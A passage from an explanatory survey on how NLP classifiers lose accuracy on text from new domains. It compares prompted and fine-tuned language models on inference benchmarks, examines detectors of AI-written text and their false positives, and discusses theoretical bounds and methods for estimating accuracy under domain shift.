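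In those cases a small labelled sample from the new domain is more useful than another comparison on the old one. Suppose two models label the same 400 texts, and 38 are labelled correctly only by model A and 22 only by model B. A leads by 16 texts, or 4.0 points. The standard error of that difference is about √(38 + 22)/400, or 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 7.8 points, which barely excludes zero.

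Such a result applies to text like the sample. A developer who expects science exam questions has good reason to prefer OPT-30B to OLMo2-32B, but the result doesn't show that OPT-30B is more robust in general. An average over several test sets can also favor the wrong model for a particular use. OLMo2-32B averages 70.2% over the seven unfamiliar sets and OPT-30B averages 63.9%, but a developer who chose OLMo2-32B for its higher average would lose 16 points on the science questions.

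## Do large language models close the gap?

A fine-tuned model learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data, including patterns peculiar to one dataset. A prompted model is given too few labelled examples to learn most of these patterns. Suppose 5% of the pairs in an inference dataset contain a word that strongly predicts the label. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 pairs would have about 500 with that word, but a prompt with three worked examples has only about a one in seven chance of containing it. The prompted model has to rely mostly on what it learned about contradiction and entailment from the varied text used in pretraining. It also has too few examples to learn the dataset's own labelling rules, so it often scores lower in-domain.

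Models may also use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash statements that each named a fictional celebrity and then described that person, and asked which celebrity fitted each description. The model got nearly every answer right with all the statements in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning worked about as well as prompting once the training data also included rephrasings and reversals written by a language model. These experiments tested recall and logical inference, not the labelling of text from a new domain, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

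A prompt can also fit one dataset too closely. *TextReg* (2026) tested methods that automatically rewrite a prompt to raise accuracy on one task. The rewritten prompts often did worse on other datasets than a plain instruction to reason step by step. On the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, one method's prompts did worse on all six datasets.

### What is out-of-domain for a pretrained model?

Measuring a source drop requires a source domain, which is defined by labelled training data or worked examples. A model given only an instruction has neither, so the only source left is its pretraining text, which mixes many domains and which developers seldom publish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad pretraining makes many target domains more familiar, but that a model can also look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining text.

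To be sure of testing on unfamiliar text, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then added typos to the test stories. Outside researchers can't do the same with a commercial model.

The test items themselves may also be in the training data, a problem known as contamination. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), test items can enter through scraped benchmark files, blog posts that discuss the questions, or instruction datasets used for later training. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes contamination by exact copies, by items with the same meaning, and by text from the same distribution as the test set. Under the third definition, every in-domain score from a random split is contaminated.

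Contamination can make the out-of-domain loss look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a model scores 90% in-domain and would score 75% on new text, but has memorised the answers to 40% of the out-of-domain test items. Its measured score is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 75 = 85%, so the source drop appears to be 5 points instead of 15. If the model had memorised in-domain test answers instead, the drop would look too large.

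The second case may have occurred with a published version of the multilingual model XLM-R-large that was trained for natural language inference. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), it answered every English item correctly on a test set derived from XNLI, a multilingual inference benchmark, but averaged 52.3% on languages with no sign of contamination. Its publisher doesn't state which parts of XNLI it was trained on. Some of the difference must also come from the languages, since the model probably saw far less text in them. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists checks that flagged XNLI as contaminated in 7 of 10 open models.

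### What fine-tuning gains and loses

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on 11 other inference test sets. They also trained DeBERTa-large, a much smaller BERT-style model, on all of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs. The table gives accuracies in percent.

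| Model | Method | SNLI | Six hard sets | Five ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

The hard sets are the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, a set modelled on difficult MultiNLI pairs (WANLI), a set about likely causes and effects (COPA-NLI), and a set of conclusions that a text implies but does not state (INLI-I). The ordinary sets are the two MultiNLI sets, fact-checking pairs, science exam questions and the rest of INLI.

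A developer who compared only SNLI scores would fine-tune either language model, but fine-tuning lowers scores on the hard sets by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini.

The three fine-tuned models are within a point of each other on SNLI, but DeBERTa-large is 11 to 17 points behind on the hard sets. Part of that gap comes from Adversarial NLI, which contains only pairs that fooled earlier models similar to DeBERTa. On the other three hard sets, DeBERTa-large averages 52.9%, GPT-4o-mini 59.4% and Gemini 65.7%. DeBERTa-large and GPT-4o-mini are level on the ordinary sets, so the larger models' advantage appears mainly on unusual or difficult pairs.

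### Does the choice of hard sets bias the result?

Stacey and colleagues counted a test set as hard if their GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70% on it. This baseline was evidently the fine-tuned model, because they counted the first round of Adversarial NLI as hard, and GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0% on that round when prompted and 66.0% after fine-tuning. Sorting by the fine-tuned model's scores tends to put the test sets where fine-tuning lowered scores most into the hard group.

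If the sets were grouped by the prompted model's scores instead, the first round of Adversarial NLI would move to the ordinary sets. GPT-4o-mini would then lose 4.0 points on the hard sets and 4.7 on the ordinary ones, so its results don't show that fine-tuning does more harm on hard text. Fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy across all 11 sets, from 73.1% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 77.9% to 72.9% for Gemini.

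The label "hard" only partly fits Gemini's results. When prompted, Gemini scored 92.3% on COPA-NLI and 85.1% on INLI-I, its two best results on the 11 sets. After fine-tuning, it scored 75.8% and 58.8%. In one INLI-I pair, whispers follow a woman as she drops an empty chip bag on her littered lawn, and the text is labelled as entailing that her neighbours dislike how she keeps the property. Fine-tuning on SNLI may have led Gemini to label such unstated conclusions neutral, although GPT-4o-mini's score on INLI-I hardly changed after fine-tuning.

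Both models improved on MultiNLI by 2 to 6 points, perhaps because it shares some clues and labelling habits with SNLI. On the other nine datasets, GPT-4o-mini fell from 70.4% to 64.6% and Gemini from 76.8% to 69.5%.

However, the prompted models saw three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, while the fine-tuned models learned to answer without reasoning first. Some of the loss could therefore come from skipping the reasoning rather than from the changed parameters, and skipping it probably matters most on difficult pairs. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning or prompting for an immediate answer. GPT-4o-mini's prompted scores also come from a single run, while the fine-tuned scores are averages of five runs.

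### Which training examples to use

Stacey and colleagues then asked whether better training examples would reduce the loss. They kept the total at 10,000 pairs and replaced up to 1,500 of them. One method chose pairs about which the fine-tuned model was least certain, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the model's probability for label c and the sum runs over the three labels. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

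| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | Hard sets | Ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuned, random SNLI pairs | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with uncertain pairs | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with pairs it had got wrong | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with short generated pairs | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with long, complex generated pairs | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |

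Choosing uncertain pairs raised accuracy on the hard sets by 1.5 points. With 20 training runs instead of five, the gain was 0.9 points and statistically significant. Choosing pairs the model had got wrong did not help, probably because many of them had faulty labels. When the researchers inspected 50 of these pairs, they disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 24% for the uncertain pairs and 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs.

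GPT-4o-mini wrote the generated pairs itself, before fine-tuning, and they covered 51 topics and styles, from farming to legal contracts. Short, simple pairs recovered the whole loss on the ordinary sets but lowered accuracy on the hard ones. The complex pairs had four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise. The researchers kept a pair only if the model gave it the same label all eight times. These pairs helped on both groups of test sets, and for Gemini they raised accuracy on the hard sets by 2.8 points. But the best training data recovered only about a quarter of each model's loss on the hard sets.

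The choice of training dataset mattered more than which pairs were selected from it. On the three ordinary sets outside SNLI and MultiNLI, GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.8% when prompted, 74.7% after training on SNLI and 81.6% after training on the same number of MultiNLI pairs. MultiNLI's greater variety of genres may be the reason, but the model trained on it still scored only 56.8% on the hard sets.

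More data from the same source didn't help either. Increasing the number of SNLI pairs from 5,000 to 20,000 raised SNLI accuracy from 92.2% to 92.8% but lowered accuracy on the ordinary sets from 81.0% to 79.2%.

### Why fine-tuning sometimes helps on new text

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found no such drawback in an earlier study, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They objected that researchers had often compared prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. In one case, the prompted model had 500 times as many parameters. They therefore tested both methods on the same OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and with the same number of examples (16 in the main comparison). The examples came from MultiNLI or RTE, another inference dataset, and the test set was HANS, in which word overlap is misleading.

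Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting. With the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning scored 11 points higher on HANS after training on RTE and 8 points higher after training on MultiNLI. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods were about equal. Results for both methods varied widely between training runs.

These findings are compatible with the losses in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Most of the prompted OPT models were close to guessing on HANS after seeing MultiNLI examples, so they had little ability for fine-tuning to damage. A model can also learn far less about a dataset's peculiarities from 16 examples than from 10,000. HANS is a challenge set for one kind of shortcut, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary text from other sources.

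Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared small and large models. They trained Basque-adapted versions of Llama 3.1 to rate other models' answers from 1 to 5. GPT models provided the reference ratings for training and the in-domain test, and people provided them for the out-of-domain test. The table shows the English results as correlations between each model's ratings and the reference ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

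| Model | In-domain, before fine-tuning | In-domain, after | Out-of-domain, before | Out-of-domain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning improved both models in-domain, but out-of-domain it improved the small model and made the large one worse. The correlations in Spanish and Basque followed the same pattern. Elsewhere the paper gives the large model's out-of-domain correlation before fine-tuning as 0.52, which would make its loss smaller but still a loss.

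With each pass through the training data, the large model gave more answers the top score. It may have learned to award points the way GPT models do, which differs from the way people do. Even the small model improved only partly. Its English ratings agreed more with people's about which answers were good, but its scores were further from the ones people gave. GPT-5.2, which the researchers did not fine-tune, reached 0.68 on the human-rated answers, higher than any of the other models.

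Small models also gained in a study of Italian medical text. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on tasks such as finding disease names in clinical notes and answering exam questions, then tested them on six datasets left out of training. The scores average accuracy and F1.

| Model | Training datasets, prompted | Training datasets, fine-tuned | New datasets, prompted | New datasets, fine-tuned |
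|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3 | 59.0 | 24.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.2 | 59.4 | 27.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.8 | 63.9 | 33.2 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.7 | not trained | 61.7 | not trained |

Fine-tuning added 27 to 42 points on held-out text from the training datasets but only 4 to 12 on the new ones. Gemma also received extra pretraining on medical text. The new datasets cover only two of the five training tasks, but the gain still shrinks when only those two are compared. On them, Qwen3 1.7B gained an average of 23.5 points in-domain and about 6 on the new datasets.

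The ranking also reversed, with the fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B leading the prompted 32-billion-parameter model by 9 points in-domain but trailing it by 22 on the new datasets. The prompted models had a small advantage on the new datasets because their prompts included four worked examples from the dataset being tested. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on a different classification task. Its small fine-tuned models beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model in-domain but fell behind it on two of three outside collections.

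A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that fine-tuning teaches a weak model the task, which helps in any domain, while a strong model can already do the task and mainly learns patterns specific to the training data. Only the judge study tested this within one family of models, and it compared just two model sizes.

### What the newest models show

Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned models that date from July 2024 and early 2025. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested newer models in November 2026, giving them an instruction but no worked examples.

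| Model | MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

All five models scored far above the 31.1% that RoBERTa reached on Adversarial NLI after training on SNLI and MultiNLI. Four of them still scored 14 to 28 points lower there than on MultiNLI. The exception is Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, but the researchers tested it on just 400 items per task. These differences may reflect only how hard the pairs are. They are not source drops, because the models had no labelled source domain.

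Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also asked whether the models recognised MultiNLI from pretraining. They deleted all the nouns from each pair and measured how much of the performance above guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − guessing) / (original accuracy − guessing).

A model that falls from 90% to 70% accuracy on a three-label task keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy, so its R is about 65. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. They could have memorised MultiNLI or used clues in the remaining words. For example, without its nouns, "The committee did not approve the plan" still contains "not", a clue to contradiction.

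The evidence favours clues over memorisation. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining text, so the researchers could search an earlier version of it for the test items. They found the premises of 72% of the pairs in Adversarial NLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's, the reverse of what we would expect if the model had memorised them. They rarely found the longer hypotheses of either dataset. When words were missing, accuracy also held up no better on pairs whose premises were in the pretraining text than on the others. However, the search looked only for exact matches, so it would have missed paraphrases.

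The researchers also built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known clues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs written to avoid its clues. When they removed words such as "not" instead, that advantage reversed. Prompted models can therefore use a dataset's clues even without fine-tuning on it, and a high MultiNLI score overstates how well they would do on pairs that lack those clues.

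These late-2026 results cover only prompting. The fine-tuning experiments used older models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would lower a current model's accuracy on new text as much as it lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

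## How do text detectors and filters fare on data from new sources?

Users of a deployed classifier often can't check its answers, because nobody has labelled the texts it receives. This is true of the detectors of AI-generated text that editors use to screen submissions. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that some writers say they were falsely accused.

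### What detectors learn from and what changes in use

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes how developers usually make training data for a detector of AI-written text. They collect human writing from before 2022, when few people used language models, and have a language model rewrite each text. Both versions cover the same subject, so the detector can't use topic to tell them apart. A detector trained this way can exceed 99% accuracy on test texts made by the same process.

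The text a deployed detector checks can differ from its training data in topic, generating model and kind of edit. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of these changes in eight languages. The team fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual BERT-style model, and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in the training data. Its F1 score was 99.5 on familiar kinds of text, 99.2 on text from new generators and 90.9 on new domains. The team then added a third label for human writing that a language model had polished, expanded or condensed. With three labels, F1 fell from 95.8 on familiar text to 61.5 on new domains.

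Detectors can still fail temporarily when a new text generator is released. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's research abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, and it improved significantly with an update in May. Its developer had reported a 99.5% detection rate on GPT-5.4. The results may differ because the developer tested longer texts or used different prompts.

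Human writing changes too, and developers can't easily collect recent examples that are certain to be human. To estimate the effect of this change, Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. The rates may be lower for whole documents because they contain more text to analyze.

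### Leaving one domain out

Researchers can simulate a new source with a leave-one-domain-out test. They train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source, as in the sentiment experiment with five collections of tweets and reviews. If two datasets have the same origin, they should be left out together, because otherwise the test source isn't really new.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, applied the test to MAGE, a collection of human and AI text from ten domains and 27 generators. They changed only the domain and kept the set of generators the same. Their detector, an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, matched or beat most of the specialised detectors they compared it with on familiar text.

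The table gives each detector's AUC and detection rate. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of AI texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of human texts.

| Test text | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains, familiar | 0.982 | 80.1% |
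| Left-out domains, average | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Best left-out domain (online debates) | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Worst left-out domain (XSum news) | 0.825 | 27.4% |

Both averages cover the same ten domains, so differences in difficulty between domains should largely cancel. The detection rates on left-out domains are still optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using labelled human text from the domain being tested. A deployed detector has to use a threshold set earlier on other text.

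### Why confident errors matter more than the average drop

Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 predictions from the ten left-out domains, half of them for human texts. In 99.4% of cases, the detector's probability of AI authorship was at most 5% or at least 95%. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were right.

Nearly all of the confident errors were human texts labelled as AI. The detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being AI-written. AUC doesn't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every human text scored 0.97 and every AI text 0.99, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.95 would flag every human text.

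An organisation could cope with 69% accuracy if the errors had middling probabilities, because a person could review the uncertain cases. Here, only about 60 of the 10,000 texts would go to review, and roughly 3,000 errors would remain. A reviewer who saw one of those errors would also see a probability above 95%, and might take it as strong evidence against the writer.

Standard training encourages such extreme probabilities. The penalty for a text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The penalty falls from 0.105 at p = 0.90 to 0.010 at p = 0.99, so a model that already labels its training texts correctly can still reduce it by becoming more certain. This objective does not train the model to be less certain about unfamiliar text.

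A few labelled examples from the new domain help somewhat. Shen and colleagues adapted a second detector with ten human and ten AI texts from each left-out domain, then combined its predictions with those of the original. The average detection rate rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, with gains in nine of the ten domains. This method still requires texts from the new domain that are known to be human-written.

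### Does more varied training data help?

Shen and colleagues also trained a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. Switching benchmarks changes the generators as well as the topics. The table shows detection rates in percent, again with 1% of human texts flagged.

| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten domains) | FAID (academic texts) | MIRAGE (five domains) |
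|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

Each column compares detectors on the same texts. On MAGE, the detectors trained elsewhere caught at most 11.9% of AI texts, while the one trained on MAGE caught 80.1%. Transfer isn't always this poor. The MAGE detector caught an average of 89.6% of AI texts across five domains of HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, more than it caught on MAGE itself.

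Detectors still had trouble with new sources when they were trained on several benchmarks. Shen and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. The best AUC was 0.61 on MAGE and 0.83 on FAID, where training on MIRAGE alone had reached 0.92.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, report results that seem to favor training on varied data. They trained four simple classifiers on 30 measured features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length. The PAN CLEF benchmark contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers more domains. When trained on PAN CLEF, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had an F1 of 96.9 on that benchmark and 67.2 on COLING. When trained on COLING, it scored 78.5 on COLING and 78.6 on PAN CLEF.

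Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's diversity may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING may be harder. The drops calculated from their scores support the second explanation.

| Classifier | PAN CLEF to COLING, source drop | PAN CLEF to COLING, target drop | COLING to PAN CLEF, source drop | COLING to PAN CLEF, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 20.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 19.3 |
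| XGBoost | 29.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Logistic regression | 19.0 | −1.0 | −7.3 | 12.6 |

Only the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF transfer badly when measured by source drop, which is how far a classifier's score falls between data from its training source and data from the new source. Target drop instead compares a classifier's score on the new source with the score of one trained on that source. By this measure, all four classifiers transfer worse from COLING to PAN CLEF than in the other direction, because classifiers trained on PAN CLEF do far better on PAN CLEF data than those trained on COLING.

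The F1 scores also obscure how many human texts were wrongly flagged as AI-written. Of 10,000 COLING test texts, 6,280 were AI-written, so a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 77. The random forest trained on COLING scored about 81 but flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts. About 64% of PAN CLEF's validation texts are AI-written, so the program that flags everything would score 78 there. The COLING-trained classifiers scored between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, so their steady scores are weak evidence that they can recognise AI writing in that dataset.

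*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing detectors on text that language models produced for tasks Wikipedia editors use them for, including writing paragraphs from retrieved sources, summarising articles and making biased wording neutral. The detectors were between 47% and 73% accurate on these tasks, where guessing would give 50%, compared with more than 93% on articles generated from a simple request to write about a topic.

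Training on the editing tasks transferred well to the simpler texts, but the reverse was not true. In English, mDeBERTa trained on paragraphs and summaries averaged 89.7% across Wikipedia, news and reviews. When Quaremba and colleagues trained it on simply generated text from any one of these sources, it scored at most 73.3% on the editing tasks. The version trained on simple Wikipedia articles relied heavily on formatting, such as the marks around section headings.

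This training probably transferred to news and reviews because its AI texts resembled human writing more closely, which made formatting and other easy cues less useful. A wide range of sources can't explain the transfer, since all the editing texts came from Wikipedia. Training on several tasks still seems to matter, because a detector trained only on summaries averaged 72.1% on the other tasks, and one trained only on paragraph continuations did little better than guessing.

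### When the source gives away the label

Adding datasets can even create a new shortcut. Suppose a developer combines ten sources, five with only human text and five with only AI text. A model can then label each text by identifying its source, without learning how human and AI writing differ. If it identifies the source correctly 96% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, four of those nine still give the right label, so its accuracy is 96% + 4% × 4/9 = 97.8%.

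A random split won't reveal the problem, because every source appears in both the training and test data. The model hasn't learned a label for a new source, so its answer may depend on which familiar source the text resembles. It might label an encyclopedia entry as AI-written just because the AI texts in training had similar headings.

Filters that separate malicious from harmless prompts have the same problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, which mixes all datasets in training and testing, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Eleven of the 17 datasets had only one label, and a separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap, which averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both labels.

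Datasets with both labels can still contain cues from how they were collected. The number of paragraphs was the most influential feature in Pudasaini and colleagues' random forest for COLING. The human texts it classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged as AI had a median of one, the same as the AI texts it correctly flagged. A person who submits a single paragraph would therefore be at greater risk of a false accusation.

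Datasets that contain only one label also make leave-one-out scores harder to interpret. A filter that flags everything scores 100% on a left-out dataset of positives and 0% on one of negatives. Researchers need to report errors on both labels, and preferably to test on left-out sources that contain both.

### False positives when AI text is rare

Test sets are often about half AI text, but a school or magazine may receive much less. Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written, depends on how common AI text is:

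precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of AI texts, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector flags. When AI texts are rare, even a small f applies to a very large number of human texts.

Detectors' performance can vary on text from new sources. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a RoBERTa detector tested on Wikipedia introductions was 85% accurate but flagged 339 of 2,000 human texts as AI-written. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) compared two training objectives on student essays from unfamiliar datasets. The standard objective penalises errors on each text separately, while the other penalises the model for ranking AI and human texts in the wrong order.

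The table applies the published rates to an invented batch of 10,000 texts, of which 200 are AI-written.

| Detector | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia test (d = 87.0%, f = 16.95%) | 174 | 1,661 | 9.5% |
| Essays, standard objective (d = 85.72%, f = 91.41%) | 171 | 8,958 | 1.9% |
| Essays, ranking objective (d = 84.16%, f = 0.66%) | 168 | 65 | 72% |

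All three detectors catch about the same number of AI texts, so the difference in precision comes almost entirely from false positives. The Wikipedia detector had a precision of 84% on its evenly mixed test set, but here more than nine in ten of the texts it flags would be human-written. An essay flagged by the detector trained with the standard objective is slightly less likely to be AI-written than one picked at random, even though that detector did marginally better than the other essay detector on essays from its own dataset.

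False-positive rates don't always rise on new data. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that detectors with 9 billion parameters flagged at most 0.02% of human texts in four unfamiliar public datasets. New generators were more of a problem, lowering detection rates by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Public datasets may still be easier than the text detectors are used on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but the false positive rates on real web pages were higher. The false positives were concentrated on particular sites, possibly because the detector reacted to page templates. An average rate would therefore understate the risk for people who write for those sites.

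## Can the loss be estimated before a model is deployed?

A developer may have thousands of messages from a new source but no labels for them. Several methods can estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled text, and in favourable tests their estimates are off by about two percentage points on average. But each method depends on an assumption about how the new text differs from the old, and the errors are much larger when that assumption fails.

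### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. It applies to a classifier h that chooses between two labels and belongs to some family, such as all linear classifiers on the same set of words:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D/2 + λ

- The source error is one minus the in-domain accuracy, so a held-out test set estimates it.
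- D measures the distance between the domains. Two classifiers from the family might disagree on 10% of source texts and 30% of target texts, a difference of 20 points. D is twice the largest such difference for any pair in the family. Counting disagreements takes no labels.
- λ is the source error plus the target error of h*, the classifier in the family for which this sum is lowest.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on target text only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of D, their disagreement rate is at most D/2 higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus D/2 plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors in the two domains.

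Nobody can calculate λ without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need a classifier from another domain. Assuming λ is small can also be a mistake. Suppose two collections contain the same kinds of reviews, but three-star reviews, which make up 15% of each, count as negative in one and positive in the other. Without their labels, the two collections look the same, so D is zero. But any classifier gets each kind of three-star review wrong in one of the two collections, so λ is at least 15 points.

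Even when λ is small, the bound is usually too loose to be useful, because D depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the family. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on clothing reviews, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing, when the source was book or DVD reviews.

A bound calculated from samples also needs an allowance for chance:

4 × √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

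Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and v measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, as in these experiments, v is 1,601. With 5,000 texts from each domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 9.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 would take about 420 million texts from each domain. The theory is more useful for comparing sources, since training on more distant categories led to more errors on clothing reviews.

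### Why unlabelled text can't settle the question

Any method for estimating accuracy without target labels must make assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, even with perfect knowledge of the source domain and unlimited unlabelled target text. The same target texts can be compatible with different labels, and therefore with different accuracies.

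For example, suppose a crude classifier calls a review negative if it contains the word "but". In the source domain, half of the reviews are negative, and "but" occurs in 90% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. The classifier is right 80% of the time, and 60% of all reviews contain the word. In the target domain, 84% of reviews contain it. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Negative reviews have become more common, but each kind of review reads as before. The share of negative reviews must then be 90%, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.
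- Writers use "but" more often, but the word means what it did before. In the source, 75% of reviews with "but" were negative and 87.5% of those without it were positive. Accuracy is then 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so choosing between 88% and 77% requires labels or outside knowledge of what changed.

### Telling the domains apart

Calculating D exactly is impractical, so researchers often train a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If e is its error rate on this task, the proxy A-distance is

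1 − 2e.

It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it never makes a mistake. Some papers multiply it by two.

*To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) uses labelled test sets from other domains to convert a distance between domains into an estimated loss of accuracy. Suppose a sentiment model loses 4, 7 and 10 points of accuracy on three labelled domains at distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A line fitted to these results predicts a loss of 8.5 points for an unlabelled domain at a distance of 0.85, assuming the new domain follows the same line. Each model needs its own line because a shift of the same size can affect different models differently, as Elsahar and Gallé explain in *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*.

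They tested this with LSTMs on 506 shifts between 23 kinds of reviews (21 Amazon categories, Yelp and IMDb), and on 56 shifts in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The table shows the difference, in points, between the predicted and measured source drops.

| Basis of the prediction | Sentiment, average error | Sentiment, largest error | Tagging, average error | Sentiment with domain tags, average error |
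|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop on the other domains | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance from the text | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance from the model's internal vectors | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
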